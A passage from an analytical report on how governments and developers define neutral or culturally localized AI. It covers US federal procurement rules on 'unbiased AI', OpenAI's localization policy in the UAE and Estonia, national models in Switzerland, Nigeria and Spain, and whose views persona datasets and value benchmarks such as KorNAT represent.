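For the last condition, the order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. A company with a published rule on objectivity, such as OpenAI, could therefore submit that rule as evidence.

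In December 2025, Russell Vought, the budget director, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

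An agency may ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. It can request the standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and details of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with another government's rules. A company that rebalanced its data to satisfy Article 10 might therefore have to disclose that change to an American agency. The change wouldn't necessarily count against the company, since data that reduce wrong answers also serve truth-seeking.

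The guidance also mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best argument for one party's tax plan, then for the other's, and compare the length, tone and quality of the answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

### What agencies did with the principles

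Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Later that month, Hickok objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that vendors could evaluate themselves and that agencies had to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organization and others had complained that xAI's model Grok violated the order, citing answers that repeated Holocaust denial talking points. According to Hickok, the administration took no action and kept expanding Grok's use.

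In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the principles into a contract clause. By default, a model must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Vendors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias with sets of questions that the government defines or approves, and correct any material bias at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't.

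The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed its own clause. Its June draft would let officials test a model without warning and keep their benchmarks secret until they acted against the vendor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

Both industry and civil liberties groups objected. A contractors' coalition argued that companies reselling someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that, because neutrality was undefined, a government that sets its own benchmarks could push developers to serve its political objectives (EPIC, 2026).

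Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

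The Pentagon kept the original terms. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with both principles mandatory and includes contract templates that each part of the department can adapt. Vendors therefore face different wording from different agencies. Vought's guidance expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 10 begins to apply to stand-alone systems, unless the budget director extends it.

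### Does neutrality need a reference population?

A tester needs a range of views to judge whether an answer is balanced. Suppose a user asks how much housing support should change. If proposals in the legislature run from a 10 percent cut to a 10 percent rise, the midpoint is no change. If the people who claim support want anything from no change to a 40 percent rise, the midpoint is a 20 percent rise, and no change is at the bottom of the range. A model could list the options without choosing a midpoint, but someone would still have to decide which options to include.

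Tests that use paired prompts often base them on the positions of the two main parties. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats identically and still dismiss a view of treaty rights that is common in a Native American nation but neither party campaigns on. The test would not detect this because it has no prompt for that view.

The order also treats DEI as ideology, and its description of DEI includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study parts of these ideas empirically, so classifying them as ideology is a contested judgment. Trump justified the order by saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," but he cited no survey in the remark quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

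Defenders of the order can reply that accuracy does not depend on public opinion. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and historical records show that those pictures were wrong. The neutrality principle also forbids only judgments that a vendor builds in intentionally and that users can't readily discover. A vendor can comply by leaving such judgments out or disclosing them, without working out where the middle of public opinion lies.

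This is a good reply for factual questions and for that narrow reading of neutrality, but it is much weaker for a clause like the Energy Department's, whose test is how a model treats different viewpoints. Accuracy alone also can't settle which true facts to mention first, or whether a grown child should ask permission before moving to another city. GSA's final clause is closer to the defenders' position because it puts factual accuracy first, but officials will still have to decide what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

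### One benefits chatbot under both rules

Suppose the government of the invented country with ten million adults buys a chatbot for housing support, which 100,000 people apply for each year. The developer trains and tests the chatbot on past applications filed online. In each group, the share of applicants who file online equals the share of people who use the internet.

| Group | Share of all applicants | Share of online applications | Wrong answers about eligibility |
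|---|---|---|---|
| City citizens who speak the official language | 30% | 47% | 3% |
| Rural citizens who speak the official language | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Citizens who speak only a minority language | 30% | 16% | 12% |
| Foreign workers | 20% | 21% | 6% |

The error rate is 5.0 percent in a test on the online applications and 6.3 percent among all applicants. Neither average shows that speakers of the minority language get wrong answers four times as often as other citizens.

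Under Article 10, the provider's duties depend on what the chatbot does. If it advises a case handler on which applicants qualify, the provider has to compare its data with the people who apply. The provider should then notice that speakers of the minority language make up 16 percent of the data but 30 percent of applicants, and it has to examine whether the shortfall leads to discrimination. The comparison also includes foreign workers, because they apply too. If the same chatbot only suggests services and pre-fills forms, it resembles the Commission's out-of-scope example, and the provider doesn't have to check its data for either group.

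Under the American guidance, a tester might submit the same claim while posing as a supporter of each main party in turn. The chatbot would pass if its answers matched, so the test would show whether it treats the parties' supporters differently. Wrong answers about eligibility also violate the truth-seeking requirement, but a vendor could report them as a single average. Vought's guidance allows comparisons across languages where necessary, and the Energy Department's clause covers demographic bias. Either could expose the 12 percent error rate if officials tested the minority language.

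Foreign workers are easier to miss. In its letter, the Energy Department says bias matters because of the government's duty "to serve all citizens equitably", though it also requires a civil rights review before a purchase. Both checks could miss people who qualify but never apply, since they appear in neither the applications nor the political prompts.

A claimant might also ask the chatbot whether to apply for a paid carer or rely on a daughter. The applications would show how often each group requests a carer, but not what its members think a daughter should do for her parents. Party prompts would show only whether the advice changes with the claimant's politics. Under either rule, the developer could choose whose view of family duty the answer reflects.

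## How developers adapt a model for a country, and whom they consult

Laws in China, Russia, Vietnam, the EU and the United States mostly leave developers free to choose whose norms shape everyday advice. When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, in May 2025, nobody outside the company knew how it would use that freedom. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said that how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT was one of the big questions, and an important one for governments choosing between American and Chinese systems. OpenAI answered it in its localization policy of February 2026.

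### What OpenAI allows localization to change

OpenAI adapts one global model instead of building a separate one for each country. Its policy sets rules, called red-line principles, for every deployment and includes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT.

| Rule or promise | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Models must not enable severe harms, such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Every deployment |
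| Nobody may use the models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic life | Every deployment |
| OpenAI safeguards people's privacy when they use its models | Every deployment |
| People can easily get trustworthy information that is critical to their safety | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Localization may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | OpenAI's own consumer products |
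| Each answer tells the user what type of content OpenAI removed for legal reasons and why, and identifies any information it added | OpenAI's own consumer products |

Advice often falls between tone and fact. ChatGPT could tell one user that a grown child should ask their parents before moving to another city, and tell another user that there is no need. The facts are the same in both answers, but the answers differ in more than tone. OpenAI presumably allows such differences, since its policy calls for models that reflect local norms, though it doesn't specify whose norms.

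OpenAI's promise to tell users about changes has the same gap. Users should see a notice when they ask about a banned subject, but they would not see one when the model's advice follows the majority's idea of family duty, because OpenAI has not removed or added a passage.

The localization policy describes governments and institutions as the parties that want localized AI. On the programme's page, OpenAI says it will engage with interested countries "through their representatives" and aims for ten projects in a first phase. It also says that what its teams hear from people around the world feeds into the Model Spec, but it doesn't say who those people are or how much their views count. Indian experts helped OpenAI write IndQA, a test of cultural knowledge, but the policy gives such experts no role in localization and describes no way for a minority organization to take part when a government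 negotiates a local version.

A company can hardly negotiate with every group in a country, and an elected government can reasonably claim to speak for its citizens. This argument for negotiating with the government is weaker where voters can't remove it or where most residents aren't citizens.

### How other companies approach it

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes one set of values for use everywhere. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should act in ways that people with very different worldviews could accept, and businesses can adjust its behaviour within limits. The constitution's implied reference population is closer to all of humanity than to any one country, although Anthropic's staff wrote the text.

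The French company Mistral released Saba in February 2025, a model for Arabic and several languages of Indian origin, particularly Tamil, trained on data from the Middle East and South Asia. Because Saba is fitted to people in many countries, a ministry that adopts it would have to adapt it further to its own country.

Google and Alibaba release some models that anyone can download and change. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore chooses the reference population when it fine-tunes these models, and Google and Alibaba don't have to approve the choice or know about it. But the models it starts with already have leanings from Google's or Alibaba's training.

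### A government version for the United Arab Emirates

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported in February that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. People familiar with the project expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it might restrict some content. Only one source, an unnamed person who had worked on it, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still working out the details.

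Retraining a whole model for one country would cost too much, so OpenAI fine-tunes the finished one. According to a person familiar with the technique, small adjustments can make better use of dialect samples already in the pretraining data. The chatbot's Emirati Arabic would therefore come partly from people who wrote in that dialect online before the project began, and whom nobody recruited to represent the country.

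G42 has close ties to the UAE government and to OpenAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser, and he runs the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

Non-citizens made up 88.5 percent of the UAE's 8.26 million residents in mid-2010, and citizens numbered about 948,000, according to the federal statistics bureau. That estimate is old, but it breaks the population down by citizenship. Many non-citizens come from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines, and those from Egypt or Syria speak other dialects of Arabic. Emirati Arabic is mainly the dialect of the citizens, so the reference population for a model tuned to it is roughly one resident in nine.

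When citizens are only 11.5 percent of residents, most citizens can easily hold a view that most residents reject. For example, if 80 percent of citizens and 40 percent of non-citizens think a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city, the figure among all residents is 0.115 × 80 + 0.885 × 40, or about 45 percent, so the majority view among citizens is a minority view among residents.

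The choice of dialect is still reasonable for a tool that officials use, since many Emirati citizens work for the government and may want to ask questions in their own dialect. It would be harder to defend in a service for the public, most of whom speak another dialect or language at home.

The political line, by contrast, need not match the opinions of any group of residents. Computer Weekly describes the UAE as an authoritarian state and notes that Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedom, ranked it among the worst in the world for political rights and civil liberties. A line set by the monarchy is a doctrine, and researchers would struggle to find out how many citizens share it, because people who disagree have good reason not to tell an interviewer.

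OpenAI's policy probably permits a chatbot to explain the government's position if it identifies the position as the government's. Presenting that position as plain fact in a consumer product would break OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts. OpenAI doesn't explicitly make that promise for government versions, though it does say that the Model Spec's rules apply wherever its models are deployed. The red line against manipulation also applies, but the policy doesn't define manipulation.

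Residents would not have to rely on the government's version, because OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE. It would adapt the global version where Emirati law prohibits certain content and tell users when it did so. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates the law.

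The partnership has since expanded. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes four agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. Under one of them, the emirate's government converts its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. A senior official said the partnership began in early 2026, according to Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*.

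It is unclear whether these systems use the version tuned to the local dialect. This hardly matters for permit checks, since the right answer depends on a written rule and not on anyone's customs. It matters more for another of the agreements, under which Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE. If the companies supplied all of them with a version built for Emirati officials, most of its users would probably be non-citizens.

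### A learning app for Estonian pupils

OpenAI's partner in Estonia is a foundation called AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian). It gives upper secondary pupils a learning app that adapts ChatGPT to ask questions instead of giving answers. The foundation had planned to start in September 2025, but before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported a delay of a few months because Estonia did not yet have the necessary rules on protecting minors' data.

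Far more people are known to have had a say in this project than in the UAE's. According to slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), President Alar Karis initiated the project. Companies and founders provide half the money, and the education ministry and an AI council provide the other half. Universities help develop the programme and study its effects, and the Estonian Language Institute, a state body, supplies text and tests for the models. The slides also describe teachers and pupils as co-creators.

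GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* adds that the institute helps make the models more culturally accurate, and that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app behave like a tutor.

The foundation and its partners held 18 events across the country, where about 950 pupils discussed loneliness, motivation, social media, creativity and the skills they might need in future. Two national youth organizations turned the results into a document in June 2026. The events were a useful way to learn what pupils think of AI and school, but the listed topics don't include whose norms the app should follow.

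The app's teaching method reflects the views of education researchers more than those of pupils. In a survey of 182 pupils in spring 2026, overall satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2, and a main complaint was that the app asks too many questions, though some pupils praised it for the same reason. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organization that advises governments, the app emphasizes learning skills because Estonian schooling is already heavy on knowledge. The designers therefore tailored it to what they think Estonian schools lack, rather than to how people in Estonia usually teach and learn. That seems sensible for a learning tool, but it shows that "local" norms can be those of local experts.

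The app's link to the national curriculum is less complete than OpenAI's description of the pilot in February 2026 suggests. The foundation's slides list "Estonian curricula" among the improvements for the school year 2026/27. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarizes an independent analysis that the foundation commissioned from the University of Tartu's ethics centre. One of the 12 risks it lists is that the app may not be grounded enough in the curriculum, Estonian-language learning materials and local culture.

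Another risk, "value drift", is that an app controlled by a foreign provider may convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's fundamental values. The analysts thus compare the app's values with state doctrine. Estonia's constitution, for example, commits the state to preserving the Estonian nation, language and culture.

The foundation and the Language Institute also assess how well models fit Estonia's language and culture, as Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports. The institute has started a benchmark that covers language, culture and safety, and plans to extend it to school subjects. Its staff may end up with more influence over the reference population than anyone at OpenAI, because they must decide which answers the benchmark counts as culturally correct.

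### Russian-speaking pupils

In the 2021 census, about two thirds of Estonia's residents gave Estonian as their mother tongue, and more than a quarter gave Russian. The learning app works only in Estonian by default. Pupils complained about this in the spring survey, but their reason was that it caused confusion in foreign-language lessons.

The public reason for AI in Estonian concerns English more than Russian. Karis told Euronews (2025) that without it, young people would switch to English and start thinking in a foreign language. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so its use could decline quickly if pupils got better help in English. An Estonian-language default chosen to keep pupils from switching to English also affects those who speak Russian at home.

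Russian speakers make up more than a quarter of the population, but the foundation's slides do not mention Russian-speaking pupils, and the programme's published results do not report on them separately. None of the 12 risks in the foundation's summary of the ethics centre's analysis is specifically about them. These omissions don't prove that nobody discussed them.

The state does consider these pupils elsewhere, as learners of Estonian. ERR News' *AI chatbot planned to take on Estonian as a second language* describes Keelekratt, a planned app that would teach and test Estonian as a second language, mainly for pupils in grades seven to nine. The Language Institute expects to spend about 600,000 euros on it. Estonia is moving all schools to teaching only in Estonian by the start of the 2029–30 school year, according to the same article.

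Supporters of the Estonian default can point to that policy, which an elected parliament adopted. If all pupils will soon study in Estonian, a learning app in Estonian prepares them for it, and an app in Russian could slow them down. This argument is fairly strong for the choice of language, but it doesn't settle which norms the app should follow, since a pupil can speak perfect Estonian and still come from a family with different customs and memories.

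If a pupil asks about the Second World War, the app should state that the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, whatever the pupil's grandparents believe. But if the pupil then asks how to honour a great-grandfather who fought in the Red Army, Estonian-speaking and Russian-speaking families might give different advice. If the institute's benchmark included this question with a single correct answer, the institute would have to choose between those families or find an answer both could accept.

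Analyzing Russian speakers' survey answers separately would be an easy first step. If Russian speakers made up the same share of the 182 respondents as of the population, there would be about 50 of them. A percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of around 14 points, so the foundation would need a larger sample to detect smaller differences.

By May 2026, the foundation had invited 19,674 pupils to use the app. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705, or 29 percent of those invited, were using it each month. On 1 September, Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that the programme was expanding to vocational and basic schools. The app, now called Iti, is not yet available to basic-school pupils, and the programme concentrates on training their teachers. The foundation's plan for the year includes 38,000 pupils in vocational schools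 and new tenth grades.

### Three publicly funded models

Switzerland, Nigeria and Spain have each paid for a national model. Their developers decided which languages to include, and on different grounds.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They aimed to cover many languages, including ones that other developers had neglected, but they depended on what people had published online. They also left out text from websites whose owners had asked that it not be used for AI training, which gave those owners some say over the training data.

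The training data covers so many languages that little of it is specifically Swiss, and even the German text comes largely from Germany and Austria. To make the model more Swiss, the developers used a written charter to train its answers to controversial questions. The charter draws on values they associate with the country's constitution, such as neutrality and consensus. They also surveyed Swiss residents, who largely agreed with the charter's principles.

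That survey links Apertus to public opinion, which a doctrine alone would not do. But respondents reacted to a text the developers had already written, and people who agree that a chatbot should be respectful and seek consensus may still disagree about whether a daughter should care for her parents. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, so it also matters whether a survey of "residents" reaches people who don't speak a national language.

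Nigeria's communications ministry launched N-ATLaS in September 2025 with a local company, Awarri, which adapted Meta's Llama 3. The released model supports Nigerian-accented English and three of the country's more than 500 languages, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. The minister's 2024 plan had been to cover five languages with little digital text, along with accented English, to improve their representation in the data that AI developers use.

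Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are Nigeria's biggest indigenous languages, and the constitution names them for use in the National Assembly alongside English. A developer with a limited budget can reach the most people by starting with these three. But the list leaves out Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people use across ethnic lines, as well as Kanuri, Tiv, Ibibio and hundreds of others. Nobody knows exactly what share of the population the three languages represent, because the last census, in 2006, did not record ethnicity.

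Spain's government funds ALIA, a family of models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates. The main model includes 35 European languages, but the project prioritizes Spanish and Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, which are official in parts of Spain. During training, the developers doubled the weight of Spain's official languages and halved that of English. Regional projects and universities in Catalonia, the Basque Country, Galicia and Valencia supply data and expertise.

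Spain's ALIA project gives priority to languages that are fully official. Asturian and Aragonese, which have some legal protection but are not fully official, don't get the same priority. Neither does Moroccan Arabic, although Moroccans are one of the country's largest groups of foreign residents.

| Model | Languages it emphasizes | Grounds for the choice | People with less or no place |
|---|---|---|---|
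| Apertus | More than 1,000, including Swiss German and Romansh | Wide coverage, limited by the text available online | Speakers of languages with little text online |
| N-ATLaS | Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English | Better data for large languages that AI developers had neglected | Speakers of Pidgin and hundreds of smaller languages |
| ALIA | Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician | Official status in Spain | Speakers of Asturian, Aragonese and many immigrant languages |

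### How a list of languages selects people

Selecting training text by language can bring in writing from other countries. Hausa is spoken in Nigeria but is also the main language of neighbouring Niger, and fewer than a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers live in Spain. Doubling the weight of Spanish text therefore gives ALIA more material from Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain, unless the developers also sort the text by country. The Basque text comes almost entirely from the Basque Country, part of which is in France.

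Including smaller languages changes the result most when their speakers hold different views from speakers of the official language. In the invented country with ten million adults, 40 percent of official-language speakers think a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city. If the developer also fits the model to the two million speakers of the minority language, the share who agree rises to 50 percent. Adding the foreign workers' languages raises it to 54 percent, which changes the most common answer from no to yes.

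These figures are correct only if the examples in each language reflect its speakers' own opinions. A developer short of text in a minority language may instead translate examples from English or the official language, which is much cheaper. Advice in the minority language would then still be based on the 40 percent figure, and no one could tell this from a list of supported languages.

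## Building a national population from censuses, surveys, raters and experts

A list of supported languages shows what a model can read and write, but not what the speakers of those languages think. Developers who want to represent a country's people usually start from census tables, opinion surveys, paid raters or a panel of experts, each of which leaves out part of the population.

### From census tables to invented people

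NVIDIA turns official statistics into personas, which are written descriptions of invented people. Its *Nemotron-Personas* collection covers ten countries, including India, Brazil, Vietnam and El Salvador. In *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, Meyer and Corneil describe the company's four stages of making a persona.

1. Personality. A program draws a score for each of five standard traits, such as openness and extraversion. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, cut off at 20 and 80. Each score falls into one of five bands, and each band has a stock description. About 38 percent of personas come out average on any one trait, and about 7 percent very high.
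2. Demographics. A statistical model draws age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place together, so that they fit each other roughly as they do in official tables. Drawing each one separately could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years, to use Meyer and Corneil's example.
3. Attributes. A language model receives this profile and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. NVIDIA instructs it to be specific and to avoid stereotypes.
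4. Descriptions. A second request to the language model condenses everything into short texts about the person's work, food, travel, sport and so on. Each text must include the person's name. The model may not mention cultural heritage directly and has to suggest it through practices and traditions.

Official tables therefore largely determine who a persona is, and a language model makes up what the persona wants and enjoys. NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for India and Brazil. For Korea, it used one of Google's Gemma models, according to its *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* (2026).

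None of the four stages compares a persona's goals or tastes with what real people of the same age, job and district say about themselves. Even if the personas' ages and addresses are accurate, their goals and tastes could therefore lean towards the norms of English-speaking countries, as Arif and colleagues found in open models.

The personality scores also depend on a reference population. On a scale of this kind, 50 is the average for some group of test-takers, and Meyer and Corneil don't say which group. They also give only one mean and one spread. If NVIDIA uses these everywhere, a farmer in Bihar and a student in Lille are equally likely to be labeled "strongly drawn to novelty".

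### The Indian personas

NVIDIA released its Indian personas in October 2025. The personas cover all 36 states and union territories and rely mainly on the 2011 census, according to the documentation, *Nemotron Personas (hi_Deva_IN)*. The public release has three million records, one million each in English, Hindi in Devanagari script, and Hindi in Latin letters. Each record contains seven descriptions, and NVIDIA counts each description as a persona, for a total of 21 million.

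The set contains only adults, but it reflects the adult population of 2011. Its 20-year-olds have the schooling and jobs that people who are now about 35 had at 20.

The records state each person's mother tongue, but the descriptions are only in English and Hindi. The set can include a Tamil-speaking fisherman, for example, but only with a description in English or Hindi. In the 2011 census, about 44 percent of Indians gave Hindi as their mother tongue.

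NVIDIA also has to simplify its statistical model, so it assumes that a person's occupation is independent of their degree, given their district, age and sex. Suppose that among 100,000 men of the same age in one district, 2,000 have a law degree and 1,000 work as lawyers. In reality, nearly all the lawyers would have a law degree. Under NVIDIA's assumption, only about 20 of them (2 percent) would, unless a later check removed the mismatches. The set can therefore have the right numbers of lawyers and law graduates but too few people who are both.

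NVIDIA also used a language model for the demographics, to estimate how people in the census's 26 broad occupation groups divide among some 2,900 detailed job titles. Students, pensioners, homemakers and the unemployed are all labeled "No Occupation" because the census classifies them as non-workers.

The census also covers religion, and an extended version of the dataset includes each person's religion, upbringing and religious practice. NVIDIA leaves these fields out of the public release, along with names and addresses, saying that the release focuses on personas. A Muslim association that downloads the public files can't count the Muslim personas or check what schooling and jobs NVIDIA gave them.

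Neither version has a field for caste or tribe. A lack of census data can't fully explain the omission, because the 2011 census counted 16.6 percent of Indians as members of Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups historically treated as untouchable, and 8.6 percent as members of Scheduled Tribes.

Caste may still enter the data through names. NVIDIA took more than 400,000 first names and surnames from electoral rolls, and many Indian surnames indicate a caste. When a language model writes about someone with such a surname, it may use what it has learned about that caste. People from marginalized castes have less access to the internet, so other people probably wrote much of what the model learned about them.

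One reason to leave caste out is that a caste label might lead the language model to write more stereotypes, for instance by giving people from one caste only cleaning jobs. But without a label, it is hard to check whether the model does this anyway. India's next census, planned for 2027, is due to record every caste, so developers will be able to reconsider with better data.

### What personas do in training

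In training data, personas mostly represent the people asking the questions. To generate practice conversations in which a model uses software tools, NVIDIA's researchers have one language model play the user and another play the assistant. They give the user model a persona from the American set, which influences what it asks for and how. They also use personas to create scenarios for logic problems and to vary the requests that a model should learn to refuse. For a small Japanese model, NVIDIA used its Japanese personas to generate everyday requests and their answers.

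Meyer and Corneil argue that personas make training data more varied. If a developer asks a language model for 10,000 customer queries, the model produces variations on a few imagined customers. Giving the model a different persona for each query makes the queries cover more of the population.

This argument is convincing for the questions but weaker for the answers. Suppose a persona is a 60-year-old widow in Odisha who asks whether her son should take a job in another city. A language model writes the reply, and the census doesn't determine whose norms that reply follows. A developer could truthfully advertise training data that match India's population and still train a model on advice that few people in Odisha would give.

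### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

A survey, unlike a census, asks people for their opinions. Researchers usually use the World Values Survey to compare models with people. In each country, a national team draws a sample, usually of at least 1,200 adults, and interviews most of them face to face. The published answers include weights to correct for underrepresented groups.

An interviewer at the door can reach people without an internet connection. But the survey covers only private households, so it misses people in care homes and workers' dormitories. It also misses people who refuse to take part or don't speak any of the questionnaire's languages.

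Researchers often reduce a country's answers to two scores, following the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The first score runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. Both come from questions on subjects such as the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable.

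Whoever builds a benchmark from the survey has to choose among its questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which describes one such benchmark, notes that some questions were less useful, either because the answers varied little between countries or because they reflected people's circumstances more than their values.

Choosing questions on which countries differ helps a developer tell countries apart, but it may exclude the questions on which people in the same country disagree most. If people in every country are evenly split on a question, their answers differ little between countries, so the developer might leave that question out.

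### KorNAT and the most common Korean answer

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a test built for a single country, South Korea. It has 6,000 questions on common knowledge, taken from school materials, and 4,000 on social values.

For the questions on values, the researchers collected 1,644 keywords from reports on social conflicts and a year of news. GPT-3.5 drafted questions from news articles about each keyword, and 34 college-educated workers edited them. In December 2023, 6,174 Korean citizens over 19 answered on an online platform, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each question got 219 answers on average. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves when asked the same question in different words.

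The keywords included "foreigner" and "multicultural family", so citizens could give their opinions on foreign residents, who could not give their own.

The respondents were younger, better educated and more often female than Koreans as a whole. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with weights for age and sex, education, region and income, and multiplied each person's weights together. For example, a group that makes up 10 percent of the country but 5 percent of the respondents gets a weight of 2.

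Some of these weights are very large. Only 34 respondents had no more than elementary schooling, and each of their answers has an education weight of 22.74, compared with 0.55 for people from junior colleges. One of their answers therefore counts as much as 41 from otherwise similar people from junior colleges. The published weight looks too high. By the paper's figures, the group makes up 2.34 percent of Koreans and 0.55 percent of respondents, which implies a weight of about 4. Even with that weight, only one or two of the 34 would answer a typical question, and they would represent everyone in Korea with so little schooling.

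### How a majority answer becomes the correct one

KorNAT scores a model's answer to each question by the weighted share of respondents who chose the same answer, not against an official list of correct opinions. The most common answer therefore always scores highest.

In the invented country with ten million adults, 54 percent of residents think a grown child needs their parents' consent to take a job in another city, and 46 percent don't. A model that always answers yes scores 0.54. A model that matches the residents by answering yes 54 percent of the time scores on average 0.54 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.50. The test therefore gives a lower score to the model that reflects the residents' disagreement.

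Koreans disagreed so much that even a model that always chose the most common answer would score only 0.450 on average. Google's PaLM-2 did best of the seven models tested, with 0.331. When Lee and colleagues merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, the maximum possible score rose to 0.626 and PaLM-2's score rose to 0.532.

The researchers added another score to handle questions that divide the public. It treats "neutral" as the only correct answer when neither side has more than half of the answers. This happens for roughly three questions in ten, although "neutral" was the most common answer to only 20 of the 4,000. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, came first on this score, while PaLM-2, which led on the other two, came sixth of the seven models. Which model ranks as most "Korean" therefore depends on whether the test counts the largest group's answer or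 "neutral" as correct when the public is divided.

The researchers also asked the models how someone from Korea would respond, which raised GPT-4's score from 0.260 to 0.332. But asking how an American would respond also raised it, from 0.260 to 0.309, so about two thirds of the improvement was not specific to Korea.

KorNAT passed a quality review by an organization that works for the Korean government. In October 2024, *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* introduced nine benchmarks for ranking Korean models, two of them drawn from KorNAT. Newer models have since replaced those that Lee and colleagues tested, but anyone who reuses the values questions with the same scoring still rewards the answers that were most common among Korean citizens in 2023.

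### What people in five countries wanted from a chatbot

Someone can agree with a statement in a survey and still not want a chatbot to repeat it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, therefore asked people to choose between chatbot answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first ran a survey and then built a separate dataset of ratings, Community Alignment.

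For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. For most requests, two answers represented opposite ends of one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions and one was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama model.

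People differed widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. For these requests, nationality predicted little about which answer someone would like. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people had scores at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

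The gap between people and models may be smaller than this figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Most of these answers leaned the same way as the models, so the main result omits much of the agreement between people and models.

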